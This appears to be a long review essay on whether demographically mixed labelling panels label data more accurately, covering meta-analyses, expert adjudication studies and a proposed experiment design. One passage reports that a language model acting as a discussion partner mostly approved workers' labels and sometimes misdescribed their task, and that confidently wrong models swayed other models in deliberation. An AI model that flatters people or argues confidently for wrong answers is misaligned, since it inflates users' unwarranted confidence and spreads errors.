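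The way researchers measure elaboration weakens both the tests of the theory and its critics' case. In most of the studies that Reineke and colleagues combined, team members or their supervisor answered questions about how well or how often the team communicated. Measures of social categorization were usually questions about cohesion or commitment, with the scores reversed. Someone who is happy with their team will tend to give favourable answers to all of these questions, which could explain part of the strong negative correlation between categorization and elaboration (−0.58). It could also explain why, in the path model, elaboration predicted rated performance but not objective performance.

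Questionnaires may also underrate mixed teams in particular. The fraternity and sorority groups that an outsider joined felt less effective but were right more often, and they would probably have scored poorly on a questionnaire about communication. Questionnaires could therefore miss a gain in elaboration that coders could see on recordings like those Homan and colleagues used.

Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, found that this mismatch is common. They reviewed 172 studies of what happens inside diverse teams, all published since the categorization-elaboration model appeared in 2004. Many researchers cited the model but often measured things that didn't match it. Most also treated team processes as fixed, whereas elaboration consists of steps that a group repeats. The average study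 had 85 teams, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.3 reliably but not one of 0.1.

### Are workplace teams a fair test of panels?

A defender of mixed panels could reply that these teams have little in common with a labelling panel, and would be partly right.

Only about 100 of the 1,105 demographic effect sizes in Wallrich and colleagues' data (9%) concerned race or ethnicity. Gender accounted for 38% and age for 35%, so the average of 0.014 mainly describes teams of mixed gender or age. Many of the experiments that favour mixed groups, including Sommers's mock juries and the artificial stock markets, varied race or ethnicity instead.

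The separate figures don't help the defender much, though. The correlation for race and ethnicity was not significantly different from zero and was clearly below 0.1. Reineke and colleagues found a small positive correlation of 0.05 between ethnic diversity and objective performance. Wallrich and colleagues also found a small positive link for diversity of nationality, but they attributed it to differences in knowledge between people from different countries, which is the cognitive pathway.

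Management teams were the subject of 48% of the studies, and most of these teams were at the top of a company. Researchers often judge such teams by the company's financial results, which depend on far more than how well a few executives discuss their decisions, so even a real improvement in judgement might hardly affect profits. But top management teams did not differ reliably from other teams in how demographic diversity related to performance, so leaving them out would probably not reveal a benefit of diversity.

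The result on complex tasks is weaker evidence against the elaboration pathway than it first appears. Wallrich and colleagues counted professional sport as highly complex because it takes great expertise. But elaboration should help most when members must pool different facts, and a task can demand years of training without requiring that. The meta-analysis shows that difficulty alone doesn't make demographic diversity beneficial, but it did not test whether splitting information among members does.

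Wallrich and colleagues also couldn't test the conditions that defenders of diversity consider most important, because too few studies reported whether members felt safe to speak up, whether the team valued diversity, or whether people worked remotely. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect the benefits mainly in inclusive settings, and an average across all teams can't show whether they are right. There is some support for their view in the finding that demographic diversity had a more negative link with performance in countries where people accept large differences in power. Wallrich and colleagues used this country-level measure as a rough substitute for how authority was shared within teams, which the studies seldom reported.

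A correlation can also miss a benefit that appears only at some levels of diversity. Suppose panels of three are right on 70% of items when all their members have the same nationality, 80% when two do, and 70% when all three differ. Researchers most often measure diversity with the Blau index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each group. The three kinds of panel score 0, 0.44 and 0.67. With equal numbers of each kind, the correlation between the index and accuracy is only 0.19, even though accuracy depends only on the mix of nationalities. Of the 534 English-language reports in the meta-analysis, 33 tested for a curve, and only one correctly checked whether the trend changed direction. It is therefore unknown whether moderately mixed teams do best.

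The most serious limitation is that most of the data are observational. A company that is doing well may find it easier to recruit women to its board, and one in trouble may bring in outsiders. Either could create a correlation or hide one. These studies also can't separate gains in knowledge from gains in elaboration. Wallrich and colleagues left out student groups unless they did something like running a real start-up, and Reineke and colleagues left out all experiments. Their averages therefore exclude most of the laboratory results described earlier and don't refute them.

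Reinert and colleagues also found that researchers had manipulated diversity in only 18% of the 172 studies, or about 31. Fewer still manipulated social identity, because demographic characteristics made up only 30% of the kinds of diversity studied. Mixed groups don't always do better in experiments. Wallrich and colleagues summarise a 2011 meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues in which laboratory studies showed no link between performance and gender or ethnic diversity, while field studies showed a clear negative one.

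The meta-analyses don't show whether elaboration would improve a panel designed to encourage it, but they are strong evidence against a large, general benefit from simply mixing a team. Wallrich and colleagues point out that we would expect strong effects of diversity to produce substantial correlations. Other influences could hide a strong benefit only by cancelling it almost exactly.

Anyone who expects a labelling panel to gain as much as some laboratory groups did needs a reason to think it would behave like them and not like a typical workplace team. Like those groups, a panel reaches many separate decisions, and it may have reference labels to score them against. But its members may work together for months, and they may have little information to pool because they usually look at the same item.

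## What is known about labelling panels themselves

Most research on labelling panels has studied either whether discussion improves a panel's labels or whether people from different social groups label differently when they work alone. Neither kind of study directly tests the claim about mixed panels, which concerns what happens when people from different groups discuss an item.

### Experts who discuss medical scans

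In the study by Krause and colleagues, each of the three retina specialists working alone caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the panel finally graded as moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, so it missed between a third and about half fewer cases than a single specialist did. Discussion mostly made small corrections to the vote. The vote and the final grade differed by two steps on the five-step scale for only 1.5% of images, and never by more.

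The specialists disagreed about what was in the image, such as whether a red dot was a microaneurysm, a small haemorrhage or dust, and about where one grade ended and the next began. Many disputes disappeared once all three had settled on more precise definitions. An organiser could put such definitions in the guidelines for people who vote separately, so only part of the gain came from pooling observations about particular images.

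This study treats the final discussed grades as correct, so other evidence is needed to show that they are better than the majority vote. Krause and colleagues provide some from a test in which they gave their AI system sharper images, which should help it find tiny lesions. Its score for detecting mild or worse disease, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the discussed grades, but by only about 1% when measured against the majority vote. If the discussed grades merely reflected who argued best, sharper images would be unlikely to bring the system's results closer to them. However, the researchers had used grades from the same kind of discussion to choose between versions of the system, which may have favoured the discussed grades in this comparison.

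A label would also be hard to trust if it depended on who sat on the panel. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, gave the same 499 retinal images to five panels of three specialists. One panel met in person. In the other four, members took turns reviewing the disputed images online until they agreed. The online panels' agreement with the in-person panel was between 0.92 and 0.96 on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. The two online panels that used a checklist of the features of the disease reached agreement in fewer rounds.

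If separate panels already give nearly the same grades, changing who sits on them can alter only a few grades. All five panels may share a mistake that their members learned in training, but a socially mixed panel would correct it only if some of its members had learned something different.

Labellers disagree much more about sleep recordings. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement* (Schaekermann and colleagues, 2019), 36 sleep technologists formed 12 random panels of three. Each panel divided one patient's night into 30-second windows and assigned each window to one of five stages, such as wakefulness or rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. All three members initially agreed on 56% of the 10,349 windows. Each member then reviewed the disputed windows in turn, read the others' reasons and cited a scoring rule for every decision. Afterwards, all three agreed on 84% of the windows.

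Discussion left 37% of the disputed windows unresolved. Disputes about whether slow brain waves were present were the hardest to settle, while disputes about large body movements tended to end in agreement. The technologists said they trusted the final labels more than their own first ones. The study had no outside record of the patient's true sleep stage, so it shows that discussion produced agreement but not that it made the labels accurate.

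Graders corrected by the same person can come to agree more often just because they learn that person's habits, even if that person is wrong. *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* reports on two trainee retina specialists whose disagreements a senior specialist settled every week. After eight meetings, their kappa for disease severity had risen to 0.91, but their measurements of how much of the retina had lost its blood supply still agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a similar scale.

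### Crowd workers who argue about sentences

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) for the main part of their experiment. The workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic and whether sentences stated that someone had lived or died in a particular place. Official guidelines determine the correct answer for 25 of the 40 sentences about places.

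After everyone had labelled alone, the researchers formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. Members discussed the item in a text chat under invented names. Each then privately chose a final label, with "irresolvable" as a third option. Another 26 workers saw how others had voted but could not discuss the item, and 24 only looked at it again. Only the workers who discussed the item improved on the first round of labels.

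The two comparison groups were very small. The researchers also excluded "irresolvable" answers from the scoring, which may have raised the discussion groups' scores by removing some of their hardest items. But the design separates the effect of discussion from that of merely learning that others disagree, which few studies of labelling do.

*Cicero* (2018) trained workers to argue and let them reply to each other over several turns, because its designers thought a single exchange of reasons was too short to clear up a worker's misconceptions. They tried the method on sentences and on a word-association game with many possible answers.

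In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025), the discussion partner was a language model, Claude 3 Haiku. Each of 133 people labelled one review and one sentence from the 2018 experiment, then explained their reasoning to the model. The model's instructions were to ask for evidence, probe for gaps and use no outside knowledge. Here is how accurate individual workers' labels were in the three studies:

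| Study | Task | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cicero* | Word association | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| Schaekermann and colleagues | Sentences about places | 47.2% | 48.9% |
| *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* | The same sentences, with a language model | 53.5% | 64.8% |

The middle row comes from a recount in the 2025 paper, covering 21 sentences and 1,003 labels. The gain is much smaller than in the original analysis, probably because the recount includes many labels from the ten most ambiguous sentences, which up to 16 groups discussed. On these sentences the workers did slightly worse than guessing, usually because they inferred "lived in" from a sentence that didn't state it. On this evidence, discussion helps very little when most of the group makes the same mistake.

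The word game was probably easier to settle because players can recognise a good link between two words once someone explains it. A debate about whether a message is hateful seldom ends with an explanation that everyone accepts.

### Which disagreements discussion resolves

In Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, groups were less likely to agree when members thought the item was a matter of taste, the category was vaguely defined or the text contained contradictory evidence. When groups did agree, they were more likely to be right if they had traced the dispute to missing context. Under the guidelines, workers were not supposed to fill in missing information, so noticing the gap probably helped them find the answer. Groups that thought the item needed more expertise than they had were less likely to agree on the right answer.

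Groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. This seems to conflict with the expectation that panels gain most when everyone has an equal say. But word counts are a crude measure of influence. If one member explains the guideline at length and the other two understand it, the panel can reach the right label even though its members wrote very different amounts.

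The researchers also concluded that their method discouraged people from simply following the majority. Groups that began split two to one ended with the original majority's answer about half the time. The other half includes groups that never agreed as well as groups that the lone dissenter won over, so the result doesn't show how often a dissenter persuaded the other two.

Some uncertain items need more information rather than more discussion. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure that estimates whether labellers are unsure because an item is ambiguous or because they see it differently. Only items that labellers see differently go to discussion, where the group writes a guideline for similar items, not just a verdict. In the most uncertain cases, the procedure reduced disagreement by 22.2% for ratings of word similarity but only 11.2% for ratings of comment toxicity.

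### Explaining oneself to a language model

The workers who used the language model had no colleague with a different background to learn from, so their gain came from having to explain themselves.

The gain rests on 71 labels, of which 38 were right before the conversation and 46 after. The model does not seem to have nudged everyone towards "no", the right answer for most of these labels, because the number of wrong "yes" labels fell from 25 to 16 while the number of right ones fell only from 18 to 17. The comparison with the 2018 workers is much weaker, because the researchers did not assign people at random to a human or a machine partner, and the two groups came from different websites seven years apart.

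The workers' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Across both tasks, the share of labels they felt very sure of rose from 57.5% to 85.3%. A developer who kept only confident labels would therefore keep most of the mistakes. The model's most common type of message approved the worker's label, and one worker assumed that other people would follow the argument because the model had. The model also sometimes misdescribed the task to the worker it was questioning.

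Some developers leave people out of the discussion. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), several models discuss a label as human labellers would. But language models often share errors. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Discussion can also spread a mistake. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), different models decided how the events in prediction markets had turned out. On the 187 questions where they initially disagreed, accuracy was close to chance whether or not a second round brought them to agreement (56.9% when it did). A confidently wrong model could persuade another to drop a right answer, and combining separate answers weighted by confidence was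 more accurate than deliberation. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that models lack the varied perspectives that make human deliberation worthwhile, and that they drift towards a common position as they talk. The prediction-market study included GPT-4o, which is now old, so newer models may be better at telling a good argument from a confident one.

### How far identity predicts a label

Labellers' backgrounds and beliefs affect how they judge abusive language. In 2022 Goyal and colleagues gave online comments to separate pools of African American labellers, LGBTQ labellers and people who belonged to neither group. Labellers' identity made a statistically significant difference to how toxic they found comments about the two groups. In the same year, Sap and colleagues found that labellers who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as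 toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The second study measured beliefs directly, and people of the same ethnicity can hold very different beliefs.

Statistically significant differences between labellers can be small. Hu and Collier (2024) examined existing datasets of subjective labels and found that all the recorded information about labellers, including their demographics, attitudes and behaviour, explained less than 10% of the variance in their answers. Most of the variation came from the items, unrecorded differences between individuals, and chance.

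If identity alone explained 10% of the variation in ratings, the average ratings of two equally large groups would differ by two-thirds of a within-group standard deviation. A random member of the harsher group would then give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 68% of the time. A labeller's group would therefore be a poor guide to any one answer.

Identity could matter much more for a panel's average than for a single label. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 within each of two groups and the group averages are 1.33 apart, identity explains a tenth of the variation between single labels. If the true score is halfway between the group averages, a panel of eight people from one group has an expected squared error of 0.94, and a panel with four from each group has 0.50. Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of a leaning that the whole group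 shares, so that leaning accounts for almost half of the uniform panel's error. As in the earlier example of mixed groups, the benefit of mixing depends on the two groups erring in opposite directions, and it will be smaller wherever identity explains less than 10% of the variation.

All these people labelled alone. Their answers can show that members of different groups notice or value different things, which bears on the cognitive pathway. But they can't show whether members of a mixed group would share more information, contradict one another more freely or check claims more carefully.

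The same is true of *Jury Learning*, a method that Gordon and colleagues published in 2022. It starts from a dataset that records who gave each label, and trains a model to predict how each labeller would judge a new item. The developer then decides who should sit on an imaginary jury, for instance by reserving some seats for women or Black labellers. The system fills the seats with labellers who fit, predicts each one's answer and combines the predictions. It repeats the draw many times so that the result does not depend on a few individuals.

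Suppose the model predicts that 70% of Black labellers and 30% of others would call a post hateful. A jury of 12 with two Black members would cast about 4.4 votes for "hateful" on average, and one with eight would cast about 6.8, so the verdict would change. Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to compose juries for moderating online comments, and the practitioners' choices changed 14% of the system's decisions.

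The method makes developers state whose judgement counts, whereas in an ordinary majority vote this is decided by who is recruited, without anyone having to say so. But the jurors never meet, and the method predicts B's answer from labels that B gave alone, so it misses the effect if A's knowledge of the gang's phrase would have changed B's mind.

### Items with no single right answer

*Perspectivism* is the view that developers should keep disagreement between labellers as information instead of reducing it to one label. If labellers split 40–60 over whether a post is hateful, for example, the 40% may not be mistaken. Developers can store every labeller's answer, train systems on the spread of answers, or, as in Jury Learning, postpone choosing between answers until a decision is needed. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* calls for changes throughout the labelling process, because assumptions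 about why people disagree affect how developers recruit labellers and count their votes.

Perspectivists often confine this approach to subjective tasks and treat disagreement on factual tasks as noise. Fazelpour and Fleisher reject that division, arguing that disagreement can improve knowledge wherever a task is complex, uncertain or dependent on particular experience, as in labelling clinical data. They use the term *perspectival homogenization* for any step in building an AI system that unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. Examples include a vote that discards the minority's answer and recruitment that leaves the minority out.

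They trace the value of disagreement to several sources besides the two pathways. When one person denies what another has said, each is obliged to give the other a reason, so more evidence comes out. People also look harder for flaws in a view they oppose, which lets a group divide the work of testing both sides. Finally, disagreement is itself evidence about how well the other evidence supports a label. If three doctors of equal skill split two to one over a scan, a user of the label should be less sure of it than if all three had agreed after judging separately.

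Not every dissenting label is worth keeping, since a labeller may have misread the guidelines or clicked the wrong button. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest asking labellers for their reasons, because a label without evidence deserves less weight and an answer that two people reach for different reasons deserves more. They also recommend recruiting through community organisations and advocacy groups, where developers are more likely to find people who have thought about a form of abuse together with others.

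These proposals draw on philosophy and on the kinds of group experiment described earlier, and the paper doesn't test them on labels. They also leave a practical problem, because a developer who weighs reasons needs someone able to judge them. If the minority is right because it knows something the majority doesn't, the majority may find the minority's reasons weak.

For items without a right answer, calling a mixed panel "more accurate" has no clear meaning until someone says what the panel should match. That could be a written standard, such as a platform's definition of a threat, or the spread of opinion in a particular population. The DICES dataset (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023) suits the second aim because it has enough safety ratings of each chatbot conversation to compare the verdicts of demographic groups.

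The choice of standard for judging labels can reverse a comparison between discussion and voting. Suppose 40% of the people whom a post describes would call it hateful. If five of them are picked at random and the label is the share who say "hateful", its expected squared error is about 0.05. If the five instead talk until everyone adopts the view that most of them held at the start, the share is always 0% or 100%, and the expected squared error rises to 0.22. The discussion makes the label a less accurate measure of the community's opinion, but it might have corrected the label if the standard were a written definition of hate that the five had been misreading.

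Elaboration can still help on such items, but it has to help in another way. A panel might raise more of the relevant considerations or make fewer false statements about the message, as Sommers's mixed juries did about the trial. Researchers can count both without knowing the right verdict. They could also check whether each member can state the opposing case correctly after discussion, which would distinguish panels that understood their disagreement from those that merely stopped arguing.

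### Panels that are both mixed and talking

The sleep study, *Understanding Expert Disagreement*, comes closest to showing how a labelling panel's make-up affects its discussions. Panels whose members worked in different places had about 1.4 times the odds of initially disagreeing about a window and about 1.6 times the odds of leaving the dispute unresolved. For panels whose members differed in length of experience, the odds were 2.0 and 1.8 times as high. Panels that mixed technologists with and without the main professional credential did not disagree more at first, and they were more likely to settle their disputes.

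These figures suggest that some differences between experts make agreement harder and others make it easier. But each of the 12 panels labelled a different patient, so the effect of a panel's mix is hard to separate from the effects of its patient's sleep and its members' personalities. The estimates can look precise because they draw on thousands of windows, but they rest on only 12 combinations of people and patient. Leaving a dispute open also isn't a failure if the window is ambiguous, and an expert's location may be a proxy for where they trained.

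We can learn even less from the study about the elaboration pathway, because the researchers deliberately hid members' identities from one another. In an early trial, three technologists met in person and sometimes joked about one another's grading style or background, and their discussions tended to favour the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. Something similar happened when they met by video. In a later trial, participants used pseudonyms and wrote comments, nearly all of which were about the recordings.

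The crowd workers who chatted under pseudonyms such as "Joyful Joliot" didn't know one another's identities. This is sensible if the aim is to stop people from deferring to status. But Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect the benefits of elaboration mainly where members know or can guess who the others are. If visible differences make people explain more, pseudonyms remove that prompt as well as the deference.

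No study described in this section compared panels of mixed gender, ethnicity or nationality with uniform ones by having them discuss the same items and scoring the results against known answers. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) describes a procedure that could be adapted for such a comparison. Retina specialists from Thailand, India and the United States worked in pairs, first grading alone and then taking turns to revise their grades after seeing their partner's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after three attempts each, a senior specialist decided. A researcher could pair some specialists with a partner from their own country and others with a partner from another country, and reveal the partner's nationality to only half of the pairs.

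## Running a panel and testing the claim

Researchers have already tested ways of collecting judgements from experts, so an organiser can use them to improve a panel without knowing whether mixed panels label better. Testing whether mixing the members improves labelling further needs a separate experiment.

### Lessons from structured expert judgement

People who need forecasts from experts often use the *Delphi* method. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, usually without meeting. According to *Individuals vs. BARD*, anonymity limits the influence of powerful or dogmatic members, and repeated rounds let people use information from others to improve their answers.

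*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews experiments comparing Delphi groups with other methods. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and the same in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, so having some structure may matter more than which one an organiser picks.

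The *IDEA protocol*, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds open discussion. Each expert answers alone, sees the others' answers without names, discusses them and answers again in private. The organiser then averages the final answers, so the experts don't have to agree with each other.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, used the protocol with five groups of five, mostly young psychologists. The participants estimated how likely 25 published findings were to hold up when other scientists repeated the research. The repeat studies had already taken place, so each finding had an outside reference label. After discussion, 254 of the 625 individual estimates moved closer to the truth, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same. The average estimate fell on the right side of 50% for 21 of the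 25 findings.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran the protocol by email with eight groups, who predicted measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also improved, but only slightly, because just one or two members changed their answer to any given question.

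### A panel procedure, step by step

An organiser first has to choose the members, and reputation is a poor guide. When Hemming and colleagues asked participants to name experts on the reef, they named men 85 times and women 37 times, but the women who took part were more accurate on average. Participants also gave ranges that were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. Women's ranges contained it 81% of the time and men's 61%. How highly people rated their own expertise did not predict their accuracy. An organiser will learn more by testing candidates on items whose answers are known.

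The members then label every item alone and write down their reasons. Labelling alone keeps one member's errors from spreading to the others, and written reasons help expose misunderstandings. One of the reef experts had estimated the density of a coral-eating starfish at 60 per survey tow, and corrected this to 0.6 after rechecking the data during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of ten, that one mistake would have raised the average by about six starfish per tow.

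Before anyone sees the votes, each member states what they noticed that the others may have missed. The IDEA protocol instead reveals estimates and reasons together. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) gave some participants in hidden-profile tasks false information about the other members' preferences. These participants were less likely to find the right answer, which Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt attributed to paying less attention to the facts that came up. Mojzisch told BPS Research Digest that 90% of group discussions begin with members exchanging preferences.

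This round has to include items where the votes agree. All three labellers of the message about the lovely weekend privately chose "harmless", so a panel that discussed only split votes would never discuss that message. If B's note mentions the gang's phrase, the organiser can still send the message to discussion. On most items, members will have nothing to add and the round will take seconds.

The panel then discusses the disputed items and those with a note that could change the label. A facilitator can ask the people with the most extreme answers to explain their reasoning, as Hemming and colleagues did. The groups that Wintle and colleagues studied had about 15 minutes per finding for private work and 15 for discussion, so a group of five spent about two and a half hours of expert time on each finding. At that rate, 1,000 items would take 2,500 hours, so most developers could do this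 only for test data and for the difficult cases that shape the guidelines.

After the discussion, members vote again in private and give a reason for any change. The private vote protects anyone who remains unconvinced, and the reasons show how the discussion influenced those who changed their votes. One of Wintle and colleagues' participants lowered an estimate from 70% to 50% after learning that a paper's sample size did not match its statistics. Another raised the lower end of a range because others in the group knew the area better and were more confident. The first participant combined a new fact with what they already knew, while the second mostly deferred to the others.

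Finally, the organiser keeps the votes from before and after discussion, because a final tally of three to nil doesn't show whether the members agreed from the start. On items with known answers, the organiser can also count how many labels discussion corrected and how many it made wrong. In Wintle and colleagues' groups, about two estimates improved for every one that got worse. If discussion makes as many labels wrong as it corrects, the panel can vote without meeting.

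### Should members know who the others are?

Hiding members' identities, as the sleep study did, may weaken both deference to senior colleagues and the wish to please people like oneself. But it also removes the cue that leads members to expect differences among themselves, so an organiser seems to have to choose between less conformity and more explanation.

The organiser can avoid part of this dilemma by keeping votes anonymous while members discuss the items openly. Wintle and colleagues' participants talked face to face, but they saw one another's first estimates without names and gave their second ones privately. The 33 experts in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* also discussed their thinking while their scores stayed anonymous in both rounds, and the organisers did not ask them to agree. Anonymous votes protect members less well on a panel of three, because once C argues that the message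 is a threat, everyone can guess how she voted.

In *Hidden figures*, the philosopher Uwe Peters suggests another solution, which relies on differences that people can't easily see, such as religion, politics or sexual orientation. Peters distinguishes *specific detection*, where members know who belongs to which group, from *partial detection*, where they know only that the group is mixed. If an organiser tells a panel that its members have different religions but doesn't say who has which, each member has reason to expect and prepare for disagreement but can't sort the others into "us" and "them". Peters argues that this keeps the benefits of expected difference without the bias, which matters most where members compete or already feel divided.

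The main evidence is the experiment with artificial stock markets, in which traders knew whether their market was mixed but not who had made each bid. It shows that partial detection may be enough to produce a benefit, but not that it works better than specific detection, because no traders saw names beside the bids. Panel members also have to explain their reasoning, which can reveal who they are. If B tells the panel what a gang in his town means by "lovely weekend", he also reveals where he comes from. Partial detection should therefore be easier to maintain when a panel labels X-rays than when it labels insults.

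It can also fail in a small panel. Suppose two of three members share a religion, and the organiser tells them that the split is two to one. The member in the minority then knows that both of the others belong to the majority, while each of the others has to guess which colleague is different. The person most exposed to bias therefore learns the most, and may become more guarded.

Peters considers the objection that people have a right to be open about who they are, and replies that the proposal applies only where members consent. Another objection is that concealment prevents people from overcoming prejudice by meeting those they are prejudiced against. Peters answers that concealment also stops prejudice from doing harm, as removing names from job applications does. This argument is stronger for a panel that meets once than for one that works together for years, whose members would have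 time to change their minds about one another.

The round of private notes may create the expectation without any mention of identity. That would help uniform panels too, so a good procedure could make the claim about diversity matter less in practice, even if it is true.

### How a study can miss the elaboration pathway

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write software that predicted people's maths scores from details on a job application. They checked 8.2 million predictions against real test results, and also tested whether changing only an applicant's gender changed the prediction. Biased training data caused most of the bias. The researchers found no evidence that women, minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased software. Only about 20 of the engineers (5%) were Black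 or Latino, so the experiment could show little about Black or Latino engineers in particular.

Each engineer worked alone on a fixed task, so the experiment gave them no opportunity for information elaboration, as Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out. The result is sound evidence about who writes fairer software in those conditions, but not about what a mixed team would do together.

The engineers' identities did matter in one way. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to be alike than those of a man and a woman, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved accuracy more than averaging two men's. This gain requires no conversation, so researchers testing the effect of discussion have to subtract it. Otherwise they will attribute to discussion an improvement that averaging alone would have produced.

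### A test that separates discussion from voting

The test needs both uniform and mixed panels, with half of each kind discussing the items and half only voting. The experimenters write three short notes for each item, such as the account's history, the gang's phrase and the fact that the sender shouldn't know the address. A computer deals one note to each member at random, so a member's identity doesn't affect which fact they hold. The experimenters invent the town and the gang so that members can't bring in relevant knowledge of their own. They also set the right answer, or reference label, when they write the item.

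Suppose the panels' average accuracy, in percentages, turns out like this:

| | Separate votes | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform panels | 84 | 85 |
| Mixed panels | 85 | 89 |

These figures are invented. Mixed panels lead by one point (85 to 84) when members only vote, perhaps because their errors overlap less, and by four points (89 to 85) when they discuss. The elaboration gain is the difference between these leads, or 3 points. Any friction in the mixed panels has already lowered their 89, so the 3 points are the gain after friction. A researcher needs both comparisons to isolate the effect of elaboration.

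The discussing panels should talk freely at first, without the round of private notes, because that round might help uniform panels enough to hide the effect. The experimenters can check transcripts to see whether members mentioned each fact they were dealt and combined it with others. Coders should read the transcripts without knowing which panels were mixed, a precaution Sommers's jury experiment lacked.

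### How many panels the test needs

Suppose accuracy varies between panels of the same kind with a standard deviation of 5 points. With *n* panels in each of the four cells, each cell's average has a variance of 25/*n*. The elaboration gain combines four averages, so its variance is 100/*n* and its standard error is 10/√*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, the gain must be about 2.8 times its standard error:

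2.8 × 10/√*n* = 3

This gives *n* = 87.1, so the test needs about 88 panels in each cell. That makes 352 panels, or 1,056 labellers at three per panel. The sleep study described earlier had 12 panels. If the true gain were only 1.5 points, the test would need four times as many panels.

The figure of 5 points also assumes that each panel labels enough items. If every panel is right 85% of the time on average, their scores will still vary by about 5 points by chance when each labels 50 items. With 100 items, chance accounts for about 3.6 points, so the 5 points can also include real differences between panels. But 100 items at 15 minutes of discussion each would take 25 hours, so the items have to be short.

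Having panels vote both before and after discussion means the test needs only two kinds of panel, uniform and mixed, instead of four. Members vote privately, discuss the items and vote again, and the experimenters compare how much each kind of panel improves. Subtracting a panel's first score from its second also removes much of the advantage of having unusually skilled members, because such a panel tends to score well both times.

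Let *ρ* be the correlation between a panel's accuracy before and after discussion. The variance of its improvement is 2 × 25 × (1 − *ρ*). If *ρ* is 0.7, which is plausible because discussion leaves most labels unchanged, the variance is 15. The comparison then needs about 27 uniform and 27 mixed panels, or 54 in total instead of 352. Even if the two scores were uncorrelated, 176 panels would be enough.

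This design needs fewer panels, but people may improve simply by looking at an item again. Hemming and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without feedback or discussion, and they acknowledge that reconsidering alone might explain their gains. This effect would cancel out of the comparison if mixed and uniform panels benefited equally from a second look, but they may not. Adding uniform and mixed panels that vote twice without talking solves the problem. At the same correlation, the test then needs about 53 panels in each of four cells, or 212 in all, which is still 40% fewer than 352.

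The experimenters should collect the first votes before revealing a panel's make-up, because knowing it may sway the votes, as seems to have happened in Sommers's mock juries. Voting first can still distort what follows, because people may cling to an answer once they have recorded it. The reef experts typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates. The experimenters could test for this effect by having a few panels discuss the items without voting first.

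The same items could be used to test the effect of anonymity, with mixed panels discussing them by text in three versions. In the first, members see each person's nationality. In the second, they know only that the panel is mixed, and in the third they know neither. If the gain comes from members expecting to differ, panels in the third version should do worst. If Peters is right, panels in the second version should do best when their members have reason to compete. Detecting a 3-point difference between any two versions would take about 44 panels in each.
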